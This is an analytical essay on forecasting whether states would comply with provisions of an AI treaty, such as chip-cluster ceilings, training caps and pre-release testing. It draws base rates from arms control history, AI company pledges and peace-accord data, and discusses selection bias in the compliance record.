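The nearest direct record for public release and internal use consists of promises by AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the parameters someone would need to steal to copy a model.

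*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on 30 indicators. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, mostly because 11 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent (16 × 17 / 5), close to the overall average for all commitments.

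The graders used only information that the companies had made public, so a company could score zero because its security was poor or because it had good security and said nothing. The study acknowledges that companies may comply without publishing evidence, and that some may lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments or other companies. Because the grades measure compliance and disclosure together, the result for model weights fits equally well with companies neglecting promises nobody can check and with companies keeping such promises in ways outsiders can't see.

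At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and more companies joined later. Each framework was to explain at what level a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do about it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risks, scored them between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria.

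SaferAI's grades describe the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them. Anyone can check whether a company kept its promise to produce a framework, but its promise to hold back a dangerous model is really tested only when it has such a model and a commercial reason to release it. The two promises would have very different verifiability scores, although companies made them in the same document.

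Even a complete record of these pledges would be weak evidence about how states behave. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may suffer bad publicity, but it doesn't release a rival from an obligation, whereas a state that breaks a treaty may lead its main adversary to stop restraining itself. Governments can also compel companies to open their records, but nobody can compel the United States or China to do so. States might therefore keep their promises better than companies but also hide their breaches better, so a forecaster can't simply adjust the companies' scores up or down.

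The record is also short, since none of these commitments has lasted ten years and some of the most relevant are only months old. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If they do, later studies may be able to grade what companies did internally as well as what they published.

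## From a verifiability score to a probability of compliance

A forecaster can turn a verifiability score into a probability of compliance only if they know how often states complied with past provisions that had similar scores. *Arms Control, Compliance, and the Law* describes much the same reasoning for treaties under negotiation, where forecasters have to infer compliance from the past record and from the inspections and openness that the parties are willing to accept.

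### Fifteen past provisions

Three surveys of the arms control record help establish whether states complied. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspectors, satellites and sensors detected breaches of nuclear agreements. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) summarises more than 35 years of American reports on Soviet and Russian conduct. Ford was a senior State Department official at the time and examined only Moscow's compliance, so some of his verdicts are one side's accusations. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) studies four cases of known violations, including the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk.

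The table below pools peacetime arms control provisions. A provision counts as kept if no party is known to have seriously broken or abandoned it in its first ten years.

| Provision | Ten years | Score | Class | Outcome | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I: reduce deployed long-range forces | 1994–2004 | 10 | High | Kept | Ford |
| New START: reduce deployed long-range forces | 2011–2021 | 10 | High | Kept | Baker |
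| Chemical Weapons Convention: destroy declared stockpiles | 1997–2007 | 10 | High | Kept, with agreed extensions | Congressional Research Service |
| INF Treaty: eliminate intermediate-range missiles | 1988–1998 | 9 | High | Kept | Ford |
| 1963 test ban: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | 1963–1973 | 9 | High | Kept | Baker |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: no early-warning radars in the interior | 1972–1982 | 9 | High | Not kept | Koch and colleagues |
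| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: no field tests of mobile or space-based defences | 1972–1982 | 8 | High | Kept | US compliance reports |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: no diversion from declared plants | 1970–1980 | 8 | High | Kept | Baker |
| Iran deal: enrichment limits | 2016–2026 | 8 | High | Not kept | Baker |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty: 150-kiloton limit | 1976–1986 | 7 | Middle | Kept | Ford |
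| START I: limit stored mobile missiles | 1994–2004 | 5 | Middle | Kept | Ford |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: declare all weapons | 1997–2007 | 4 | Middle | Not kept | Libya's disclosure in 2011 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: no secret weapons programmes | 1970–1980 | 4 | Middle | Not kept | Baker |
| Biological Weapons Convention: no production | 1975–1985 | 1 | Low | Not kept | Ford |
| Iran deal: no computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices | 2016–2026 | 1 | Low | Unknown | Statements by inspectors |

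Nine of the scores are new. The INF Treaty loses a point for undeclared activity because states can hide mobile missiles. The 1963 test ban loses one for timing because detecting a test doesn't undo it. The radar rule loses one for distinguishability because the Soviet Union could claim an early-warning radar was for tracking satellites. Rules that apply only to declared stocks or plants score 2 for undeclared activity. The duty to declare all chemical weapons and the ban on secret nuclear programmes both score 0 on that item and 1 on the rest, which puts them one point above the low class. Hindsight may have influenced all of these scores.

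The radar is the most surprising failure. Koch and colleagues write that when the treaty was signed, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because detection was almost certain. The Soviet Union built one anyway, assuming it could tolerate the American response. A high verifiability score therefore does not rule out a breach by a government that isn't afraid of being caught.

States kept seven of the nine provisions in the high class, two of the four in the middle class, and not the one low-class provision whose outcome is known. Overall, they kept 9 of 14, or 64 per cent. Fourteen outcomes are very little evidence. If verifiability had no effect on compliance, randomly assigning the same outcomes to the provisions would put at least seven of the nine successes in the high class about one time in five.

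The table omits oil tankers because the tanker evidence concerns shipowners and crews, and it omits wartime rules and company pledges for similar reasons. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different rows. For example, the Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, required its members to let one another fly over their territory and take photographs. A state whose flight is refused knows at once, so this duty would belong in the high class. According to Ford, Russia restricted flights in breach of the treaty from 2004 to 2008. Adding that failure would lower the rate for the high class from 78 to 70 per cent.

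### How counting rules change the rates

The same conduct can produce very different compliance rates. The INF Treaty was in force for about 31 years, and Ford dates Russia's first flight tests of the banned missile to 2008, 11 years before the treaty ended. Counting only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, there are four ways to describe this record:

- Over the treaty's whole life, the parties did not keep the ban.
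- One of the two parties kept it, a rate of 50 per cent.
- Of 62 party-years (one party bound for one year), about 51 passed without a known breach, a rate of 82 per cent.
- In the first ten years, both parties kept it.

Counting party-years is especially misleading for treaties with many members. Suppose the Biological Weapons Convention had 100 members throughout its first ten years. The Soviet Union was in breach for all ten and South Africa for about four, so about 986 of the 1,000 party-years would be compliant. That rate of 99 per cent would be far too high for predicting how a state will behave if it wants the forbidden weapon and can build it.

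For an AI treaty led by the United States and China, it is best to count whether both countries kept a provision, because a breach by either would probably end the treaty. The table is stricter and counts a serious breach by any party. This affects the table's middle class of provisions, where Libya hid some of its chemical weapons and Yugoslavia resumed work on nuclear weapons in 1974 while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A forecaster interested only in great powers would drop the ban on secret nuclear programmes, since it does not bind the five recognised nuclear powers. Whether the duty to declare chemical weapons counts as breached would then depend on American findings in 2003 and 2005 that Russia's declarations were incomplete.

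The base rate also depends on how serious a breach must be to count as a failure. In 1991, the United States declared that Soviet underground tests had violated the 1963 test ban ever since it took effect, because radioactive material escaped into the atmosphere. That breached the treaty's terms, but the Soviet Union was not secretly testing bombs in the open air. Ford also mentions early compliance problems under the INF Treaty that the two sides later resolved. Counting both cases as failures reduces the number of successes in the high-verifiability class from seven to five.

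Iran's enrichment limits are also hard to classify, because Iran exceeded them only after the United States had left the deal. The case counts as a failure, whoever was to blame, when estimating whether a limit will still hold after ten years, but it should be left out when estimating whether a state will cheat while others honour their side, because the deal ended too early to tell.

Finally, the result depends on when someone does the counting. The last row of this table includes only breaches that were public and either proved or admitted by the end of the tenth year:

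| Counting rule | High | Middle | Low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches known today | 7 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 64% |
| Technical breaches count too | 5 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 50% |
| Iran's enrichment limits left out | 7 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 69% |
| Only breaches proved or admitted within ten years | 8 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 93% |

Later discoveries changed one of the nine verdicts in the high class, two of the four in the middle class and the only one in the low class. Breaches of rules that nobody can check are undercounted because some are discovered late and others, presumably, never. Baker doubts that many nuclear weapons programmes remain secret, partly because states build such weapons for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know. But a state that secretly trained a powerful AI model could profit from it without telling anyone. The range for the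 low class should therefore extend well below the compliance rate in the recorded cases.

Whole treaties raise the same difficulties. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, assessed 37 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional weapons or kept them out of certain areas. His table lists 18 successes, 10 failures, 4 mixed results and 5 agreements overtaken by events. Dividing the successes by all 37 gives 49 per cent. Leaving out the agreements overtaken by events and counting mixed results as successes gives 22 of 32, or 69 per cent. (His measure is success rather than compliance, and he rates the INF Treaty as mixed.)

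Different counting rules also explain why experts can seem to disagree about the overall record of arms control. Koch and colleagues write that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed", though they accept that their sample is skewed. Baker finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. These statements can both be true, because Koch and colleagues count any violation during an agreement's life, while Baker counts only serious violations that the system failed to detect.

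### Adjusting for a small sample

With so few cases, the raw rates are too extreme to use. Nobody should conclude from one failure that states never keep provisions that are hard to check. A standard remedy is to pull each class's rate towards the overall rate, and to pull harder when the class has fewer cases:

Adjusted rate = (*k* + *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the class, *k* is how many of them states kept, *r* is the overall rate and *m* is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in cases. In an invented example, states kept 2 of the 6 provisions in a class, the overall rate is 70 per cent and *m* is 4. The adjusted rate is then (2 + 4 × 0.7) / (6 + 4) = 48 per cent, compared with a raw rate of 33 per cent. The formula in effect adds four imaginary cases, of which states kept 2.8.

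Applied to the pooled table, with its overall rate of 64 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Class | Raw rate | Weight of 2 | Weight of 4 | Weight of 10 | 90% range, weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 78% | 75% | 74% | 71% | 52–91% |
| Middle | 50% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 29–83% |
| Low | 0% | 43% | 51% | 58% | 18–84% |

The choice of weight hardly affects the estimate for the high class, which has nine cases of its own, but it almost entirely determines the estimate for the low class. The 51 per cent figure there mostly reflects the overall rate, which comes largely from provisions that were easier to check. A forecaster should choose the weight before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that gives the answer they want.

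The ranges overlap a great deal, and they are still too narrow because they were calculated as if the 14 outcomes were independent. The outcomes come from only ten agreements, and Moscow was a party to all ten.

A simple correction shows how far undetected breaches could lower the rate for the low class. If only a share *d* of breaches ever becomes known, then:

True rate = 1 − (1 − recorded rate) / *d*

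If 70 per cent of breaches come to light (*d* = 0.7), a recorded compliance rate of 51 per cent implies a true rate of about 31 per cent. If only 60 per cent do, the true rate is about 19 per cent. Nobody knows the right value of *d*, but it is surely below 1 for this class.

### Doubt about the class

Many of the AI provisions are within a point of another class, so a forecast based on one class would be too sensitive to a single disputed score. Averaging the rates of the plausible classes, weighted by how likely each is to be the right one, reduces this sensitivity. For example, if a forecaster gives 70 per cent weight to the invented class, which has a compliance rate of 48 per cent, and 30 per cent weight to another with a rate of 70 per cent, the result is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.70, or about 55 per cent.

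The next table does the same with the rates from the pooled provisions. For a score on the edge of a class, the table gives 70 per cent weight to that class's rate and 30 per cent to its neighbour's. The last column assumes that 70 per cent of breaches in the low class are discovered.

| AI provision | Score today | Classes and weights | Probability kept | With hidden breaches in the low class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
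| Ceiling on large chip clusters | 8 | High 70%, middle 30% | 69% | 69% |
| Tests before public release | 7 | Middle 70%, high 30% | 62% | 62% |
| 16-chip rule | 4 | Middle 70%, low 30% | 55% | 49% |
| Training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | Low 70%, middle 30% | 53% | 39% |
| Ban on all research to improve general-purpose AI | 1 | Low 100% | 51% | 31% |

These are starting estimates, and the pattern is more informative than the individual numbers. Before the correction for hidden breaches, the estimated probability of compliance is only 18 percentage points higher for the most verifiable provision than for the least verifiable one. The correction widens the gap to 38 points. Most of the case for expecting poor compliance with the research ban therefore rests on an assumption about unrecorded breaches.

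A forecaster should then adjust for what the classes leave out. For example, the past provisions bound governments that mostly owned the weapons in question, whereas companies own most AI chips. But lowering the estimate for the training cap because hidden data centres are hard to find would count that difficulty twice, since the score already covers it. Lowering the estimate for hidden breaches after using the last column would also be double-counting, because that column already allows for them.

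### The chance that states keep every provision

A treaty may fail in its purpose if states break any one of its main provisions. Suppose four provisions have probabilities of 85, 70, 50 and 65 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that states keep all four is:

0.85 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.65 ≈ 0.19

The four numbers alone do not determine that figure, which could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. It can't exceed 50 per cent, because states can't be more likely to keep all four provisions than to keep the one they are least likely to keep. It could be zero, because the chances of failure (15, 30, 50 and 35 per cent) add up to 130 per cent, which is enough for at least one provision to fail in every possible future.

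The lower end would require breaches never to occur together. There is some reason to expect this, because a state that wants a forbidden model needs only one way to get it. A government with a hidden data centre, for example, has no need to falsify its records at declared ones. But several stronger factors make breaches more likely to occur together.

The most important factor is the relationship between the parties. In Ford's account, Russia was developing the missile banned by the INF Treaty by the mid-2000s, restricted Open Skies flights from 2004 and suspended its part in a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007. Compliance had improved as the Cold War ended. Within a few years, the Soviet Union dealt with American complaints about the INF Treaty, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation and began to dismantle it. Russia did not break every treaty, however, and continued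 to comply with New START while it was breaking the INF Treaty.

AI provisions would also depend on one another directly. To break the training cap, a state would need chips hidden in breach of the 16-chip rule. One technical body would inspect for both, so a government that expelled the inspectors would remove the checks on every provision at once. A government that caught its rival breaking one rule might also stop observing all of them.

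*Network Perspective on the Efficiency of Peace Accords Implementation* (Dambanemuya, Joshi and Horvát) compared the nine civil war peace agreements that the parties carried out best with the nine they carried out worst. The two groups contained much the same combinations of provisions and differed clearly only in what the parties did in the first three years. This suggests that something about each conflict, rather than the list of promises, affected how the parties carried out many provisions at once.

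A small model shows what such a common cause does to the odds. Let relations between the main parties hold with probability 70 per cent and collapse with probability 30 per cent. Within each case, treat the provisions as independent. The invented values below give the same four overall probabilities as before:

| Provision | If relations hold | If relations collapse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 57% | 85% |
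| B | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| C | 65% | 15% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| All four kept | 43% | 1% | 30% |

The chance that states keep all four provisions rises from 19 to 30 per cent, and the chance that they break all four rises from less than 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. On average they still keep 2.7 of the four.

The uncorrected estimates for the 16-chip rule, the training cap and a ban on all research are 55, 53 and 51 per cent. The probability of compliance with all three is about 15 per cent if the outcomes are independent, and can't exceed 51 per cent even if they are correlated. A forecaster who expects relations between the United States and China to affect all three should choose a figure above 15 per cent. Forecasting those relations first, then estimating compliance with each provision under good and bad relations, would be better still.

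### Data that could improve the rates

Adding cases would improve the estimates more than refining the formulas would. If the true compliance rate in a class is 70 per cent, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with nine provisions and less than 5 with 100.

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University, which covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, is the obvious place to find more treaties. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists separate datasets on the agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, their verification mechanisms and the links between agreements. None of these datasets records whether states complied with the agreements, although the Centre describes implementation as part of the project.

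The database would already help with scoring. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used it to sort agreements into four levels of oversight: independent verification, reporting by the states themselves, consultation, and none. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. An Alva Myrdal Centre analysis of individual clauses also found ten that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of verification, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. Such clauses are directly relevant to the items for access and undeclared activity.

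The four levels would make poor verifiability classes because states can sometimes check a promise without inspectors, as they could with the Washington Naval Treaty. The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases in Antarctica, which would be hard to hide. Yet it gets only 17.35 out of 100 on the Composite Verification Intensity Score of Miars and colleagues, less than the Biological Weapons Convention. The Iran deal has the fourth-highest score, 48.82, but its enrichment limits failed within four years.

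Researchers can also use the database to study whether states join treaties. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features of agreements explain why some states sign but never ratify. None of the features tested, including the number of verification mechanisms, had a statistically significant effect. The result doesn't show whether states comply after ratification, which researchers would have to establish treaty by treaty. If each agreement contained three main provisions, they would need to reach 384 verdicts, each with the problems of seriousness, timing and blame that Iran and the 1963 test ban illustrate.

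The Peace Accords Matrix, a project at the University of Notre Dame, has already done this kind of work for civil wars. It tracks 51 types of provision in 34 comprehensive peace agreements. *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012* (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015) introduced the data, which follow each agreement for up to ten years. Coders rate each provision every year from 0 (no implementation) to 3 (full implementation). Not every agreement contains every type, so there are 724 combinations of agreement and provision, about 50 times the number of outcomes in the pooled table.

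These data show large differences between promises in the same kind of agreement. Dambanemuya and colleagues express each provision type's total as a share of the maximum possible. The average is 0.75. Provisions for a United Nations transitional authority, peacekeepers, international arbitration and independence referendums scored the maximum of 1. Media reform, reparations, natural resource management and commissions to deal with damage or loss scored 0.5 or less.

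The average of 0.75 includes partial credit for partial implementation, so it is higher than the share of provisions that the parties fully implemented. By one count of the Matrix data, they fully implemented only half of the provisions and made little or no progress on 28 per cent. A forecaster who needs a yes-or-no outcome must therefore decide which ratings count as compliance, and that decision alone could move the base rate by more than 20 percentage points.

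The pattern is broadly what we would expect if verifiability improved compliance, since anyone can see whether peacekeepers have arrived, while media reform is gradual and people can dispute whether it has happened. But there are other explanations. The United Nations supplies the peacekeepers, so the parties don't have to do most of the work themselves. Reparations cost a government money, and natural resources are often what the two sides fought over.

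Researchers could test these explanations against each other. Two people who had not seen the implementation ratings could score all 51 types on the five-item sheet, and a third could rate how demanding each type is to carry out. If verifiability still predicted implementation among similarly demanding provisions, that would be the first real evidence for the sheet. The rates would transfer poorly to an AI treaty, because most peace provisions require the parties to do something, such as hold an election or release prisoners, whereas limits on chips and training require them to refrain from doing something. A state may break a training cap without leaving any public sign, whereas everyone would notice if an election never took place.

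## How the choice of what to sign distorts the base rates

The tanker comparison held the countries and the period fixed, but the pooled table of arms control provisions holds neither fixed. It also contains only promises that states were willing to make. The argument against taking base rates from such a table has five steps:

1. States choose which promises to make, because a treaty binds only those that consent to it.
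2. They also choose how to check each promise.
3. Both choices depend partly on how much the parties expect to want to break the promise.
4. The provisions in the record are therefore not a random sample of possible promises, and their verifiability may be related to the temptation to cheat.
5. So the compliance rate for a class may be wrong for a new promise with the same score, and the differences between classes may have little to do with verifiability.

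The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the 1963 test ban illustrates the third. If it had covered underground tests, which required inspectors to verify, the table would have another hard-to-check provision, and nobody knows whether the two superpowers would have complied with it. We can't tell from this argument how large the distortion is, or whether it raises or lowers the base rates.

### High compliance with undemanding treaties

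Political scientists and lawyers debated this in the 1990s. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, defended what became known as the managerial view. They argued that states generally tend to comply because reconsidering every rule takes officials time and effort, a treaty already reflects the interests of those who negotiated it, and governments feel bound by their agreements. In their view, when states fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or the required changes take time. They concluded that other parties should treat most breaches as problems to solve together rather than offences to punish.

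Chayes and Chayes call the tendency to comply an assumption, and doubt that anyone could test it. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia throughout, and it isn't clear how to count those borders in a compliance rate. A forecaster who gives one verdict per provision after ten years avoids some of this difficulty, but still has to decide what counts as one provision.

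Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered the managerial view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that compliance is generally high, but think this may be because most treaties require little. They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She finds few mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district or at 15 in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, even though orchestras that rehearse less probably choose easier music.

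Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the agreed cuts get deeper. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

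Some famous arms control agreements were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. START I cut missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, but Downs and colleagues point out that such cuts look deep only compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

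States kept seven of the nine provisions in the high-verifiability class, or 78 per cent. Three of those seven come from the INF Treaty, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which were concluded between 1987 and 1993, as the Cold War ended or just afterwards. Without these three, states kept four of six, or 67 per cent, so allowing for the objection lowers the rate for this class, but not by much.

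Downs and colleagues also describe the severe compliance problems of the Washington Naval Treaty, which was among the most ambitious arms control agreements ever made. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Foreign navies could easily count battleships, but a ship's true tonnage was much harder to establish. This is some evidence that verifiability matters even in a demanding treaty.

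Chayes and Chayes write that negotiators who doubt that states will comply may settle for a looser agreement, which is the same selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe. The two sides disagree about whether deeper treaties would need stronger enforcement and about why states break their promises. None of the five failures in the pooled table came mainly from ambiguity or a lack of means, but the table includes only serious breaches, so it leaves out most of the ambiguous cases that the managerial view emphasises.

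Later researchers tried to separate the two explanations statistically. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict certain payments abroad. She found strong evidence that states complied because of the conditions that had led them to make the commitment, rather than because they had made it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed her results and argued that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and make them comply more.

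### Technologies with few or no agreements

The promises that states never made are missing from any compliance table, and many of them have something in common. Vaynman and Volpe, whose codebook supplied the idea of distinguishability, sorted their 29 episodes into four groups:

| Can others tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is the technology used? | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
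|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Widely | 16 | Many |
| No | Narrowly | 6 | 3 |
| No | Widely | 5 | 1 |

The last group consists of cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. Both saw dangers in an arms race in space, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, couldn't find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to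 try might reveal too much about American forces. Poor relations can't fully explain the failure, because the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles that were easy to recognise, during the first round of talks in June 1979.

Agreements can also be missing for other reasons. Vaynman and Volpe note, for example, that states had little interest in limiting hypersonic vehicles, so the lack of a treaty on them is little evidence about verification.

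Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the group that is hard to distinguish and widely used. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology, because they are large physical installations with many uses. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a provision on military AI has at most one historical match. A forecaster can still group it with other low-scoring provisions, but should acknowledge that nearly all of the most similar provisions were never agreed to.

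The missing cases bear on whether states will sign a provision, which is a separate forecast:

P(signed and kept) = P(signed) × P(kept, if signed)

The uncorrected estimate that states will comply with the training cap if they adopt it was 53 per cent. If a forecaster gives adoption a 5 per cent chance, the chance that states adopt the cap and comply with it is less than 3 per cent.

### How access can prevent an agreement

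Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many arms control agreements are never reached because monitoring must meet two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough to reassure one side that the other isn't cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage and would rather use it than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if reassuring one side takes more access than the other can safely allow.

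Their model shows how the temptation to cheat raises the first requirement. Suppose a state considers arming in secret. Let λ be the chance that its effort succeeds in a given period, *G* the gain from success and *k* the cost of trying. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will comply if:

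[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, either because its new weapons become known or because monitors catch it first. The right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 1 for *k*, 20 for *G* and 0.2 for λ, monitors need to catch only about 13 per cent of unfinished efforts. That rises to 63 per cent if the gain doubles, or to 50 per cent if the chance of quick success doubles instead.

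If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always agree to enough of them, even when the temptation to cheat was strong. Agreement is harder when inspectors would also see other secrets. Such exposure is more likely when the forbidden item is small, quick to produce or similar to something permitted, and when it shares a site with military or political secrets.

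Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The powers limited large warships, which they could check through espionage, but not their armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

In the model, states sign a treaty only when monitoring is good enough to overcome the temptation to cheat, so they keep every treaty they sign. Verifiability would then predict which treaties states sign, but not which ones they keep. Real governments misjudge each other and circumstances change, so some treaties fail. The model still gives a reason to expect a weaker relationship between verifiability and compliance among signed treaties than among all possible ones.

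### Why the bias can run in either direction

States may leave a promise unchecked because nobody wants to break it, and reserve their strongest inspections for promises that tempt them to cheat. If so, the compliance record will understate how much verification helps. But the governments most willing to admit inspectors may be those that already intend to comply, in which case the record will overstate it.

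A set of invented compliance rates shows how large the effect can be:

| Temptation to cheat | Easy to check | Hard to check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| High | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Suppose that 80 per cent of the easy-to-check promises are highly tempting to break, but only 20 per cent of the hard-to-check ones are. The overall compliance rates are 75 per cent for easy-to-check promises and 78 per cent for hard-to-check ones, so verifiability seems to make no difference. If the proportions are reversed, the rates are 90 and 42 per cent, a gap of 48 points, which is more than verifiability contributes at either level of temptation. A forecaster who looked only at the overall rates could start from 78 or 42 per cent for a tempting, hard-to-check promise, when the right figure is 30.

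The five-item sheet gives some protection against this distortion because it doesn't simply count inspections. But negotiators choose the wording and the rights of access, so the scores for those items may still reflect how tempted the parties expected to be to cheat.

The ratification study by Sánchez García and colleagues found no sign that strict checks drive states away, but it covers only the last stage of the process, after negotiators have settled on the checks. The talks on anti-satellite weapons, for example, never produced a treaty to ratify.

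### When a forecaster can ignore the cause

Much of this may not matter to a forecaster, who needs to know how often states keep promises of a given kind but not why. A car insurer can charge less to drivers who choose to fit a tracking device, even if the device has no effect and careful drivers are just more likely to want one. Similarly, if high scores have been associated with high compliance among signed treaties, a forecaster can use that pattern for the next signed treaty. The promises that states refused to sign don't matter here, because the forecast assumes a signature.

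The insurer's discount stops making sense if the law requires every driver to fit the device. Treaty forecasts fail in the same way when advocates add inspections to a promise that states dislike. Adding inspectors to a training cap might raise its verifiability score by several points, but governments would be just as eager to train large models. The higher base rate would come from states that had accepted inspection in other circumstances, perhaps because they had little to hide. But inspections might also help more than the record suggests. In the first invented case above, the record shows no benefit from verification, yet compliance with a promise that is tempting to break rises from 30 to 70 per cent when the promise is made easy to check.

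Iraq was an unwilling host to weapons inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council made disarmament under inspection a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and it came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow the regime. The outside world therefore never became confident enough that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. A scorer who looked only at the inspectors' formal rights would have given Iraq too high a score for access.

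Before using a base rate, a forecaster should therefore ask what made the new provision possible to sign. If better technology has made monitoring less intrusive, the score already reflects the change and the base rate is a reasonable guide. It is a worse guide if governments signed under pressure, or under political conditions that may soon change. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A ten-year treaty signed for that reason may have to survive for most of its term after the uncertainty has gone.

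The association can also change while a treaty's text stays the same. Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that when states comply on condition that others do, each breach they discover makes further breaches more likely. He found strong support in data on violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules. A forecast for an AI treaty's tenth year should therefore change if someone discovers a serious breach in its second year.

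### Rating the temptation to cheat separately

The most practical check is to rate each provision a second time, for the temptation to breach it, and to compare only provisions with similar ratings. This rating depends mostly on how far the provision would make a state depart from what it would otherwise do, and how much the state would gain from a successful breach. It excludes the chance of detection, which the verifiability score covers, and the speed of the gain, which already affects the score for timing.

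States differ in how tempted they are to cheat, so the rating should describe the important party with the most reason to do so. For an AI treaty, which party that is may depend on who is ahead. Daley notes that a state that is behind might welcome monitoring, while a leader that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to take part.

One plausible set of ratings for the 14 known outcomes treats five provisions as highly tempting to break: the INF Treaty's ban, Iran's enrichment limits, the duty to declare all chemical weapons, the ban on secret nuclear programmes and the ban on producing biological weapons. The compliance record then looks like this:

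| Verifiability class | Kept, low temptation | Kept, high temptation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Middle | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Low | No cases | 0 of 1 |
| All | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |

On these ratings, temptation predicts compliance much better than verifiability does. Among the provisions with low temptation, the middle verifiability class did at least as well as the high class. Among the tempting provisions, the only success was in the high verifiability class, but five cases are too few to establish anything.

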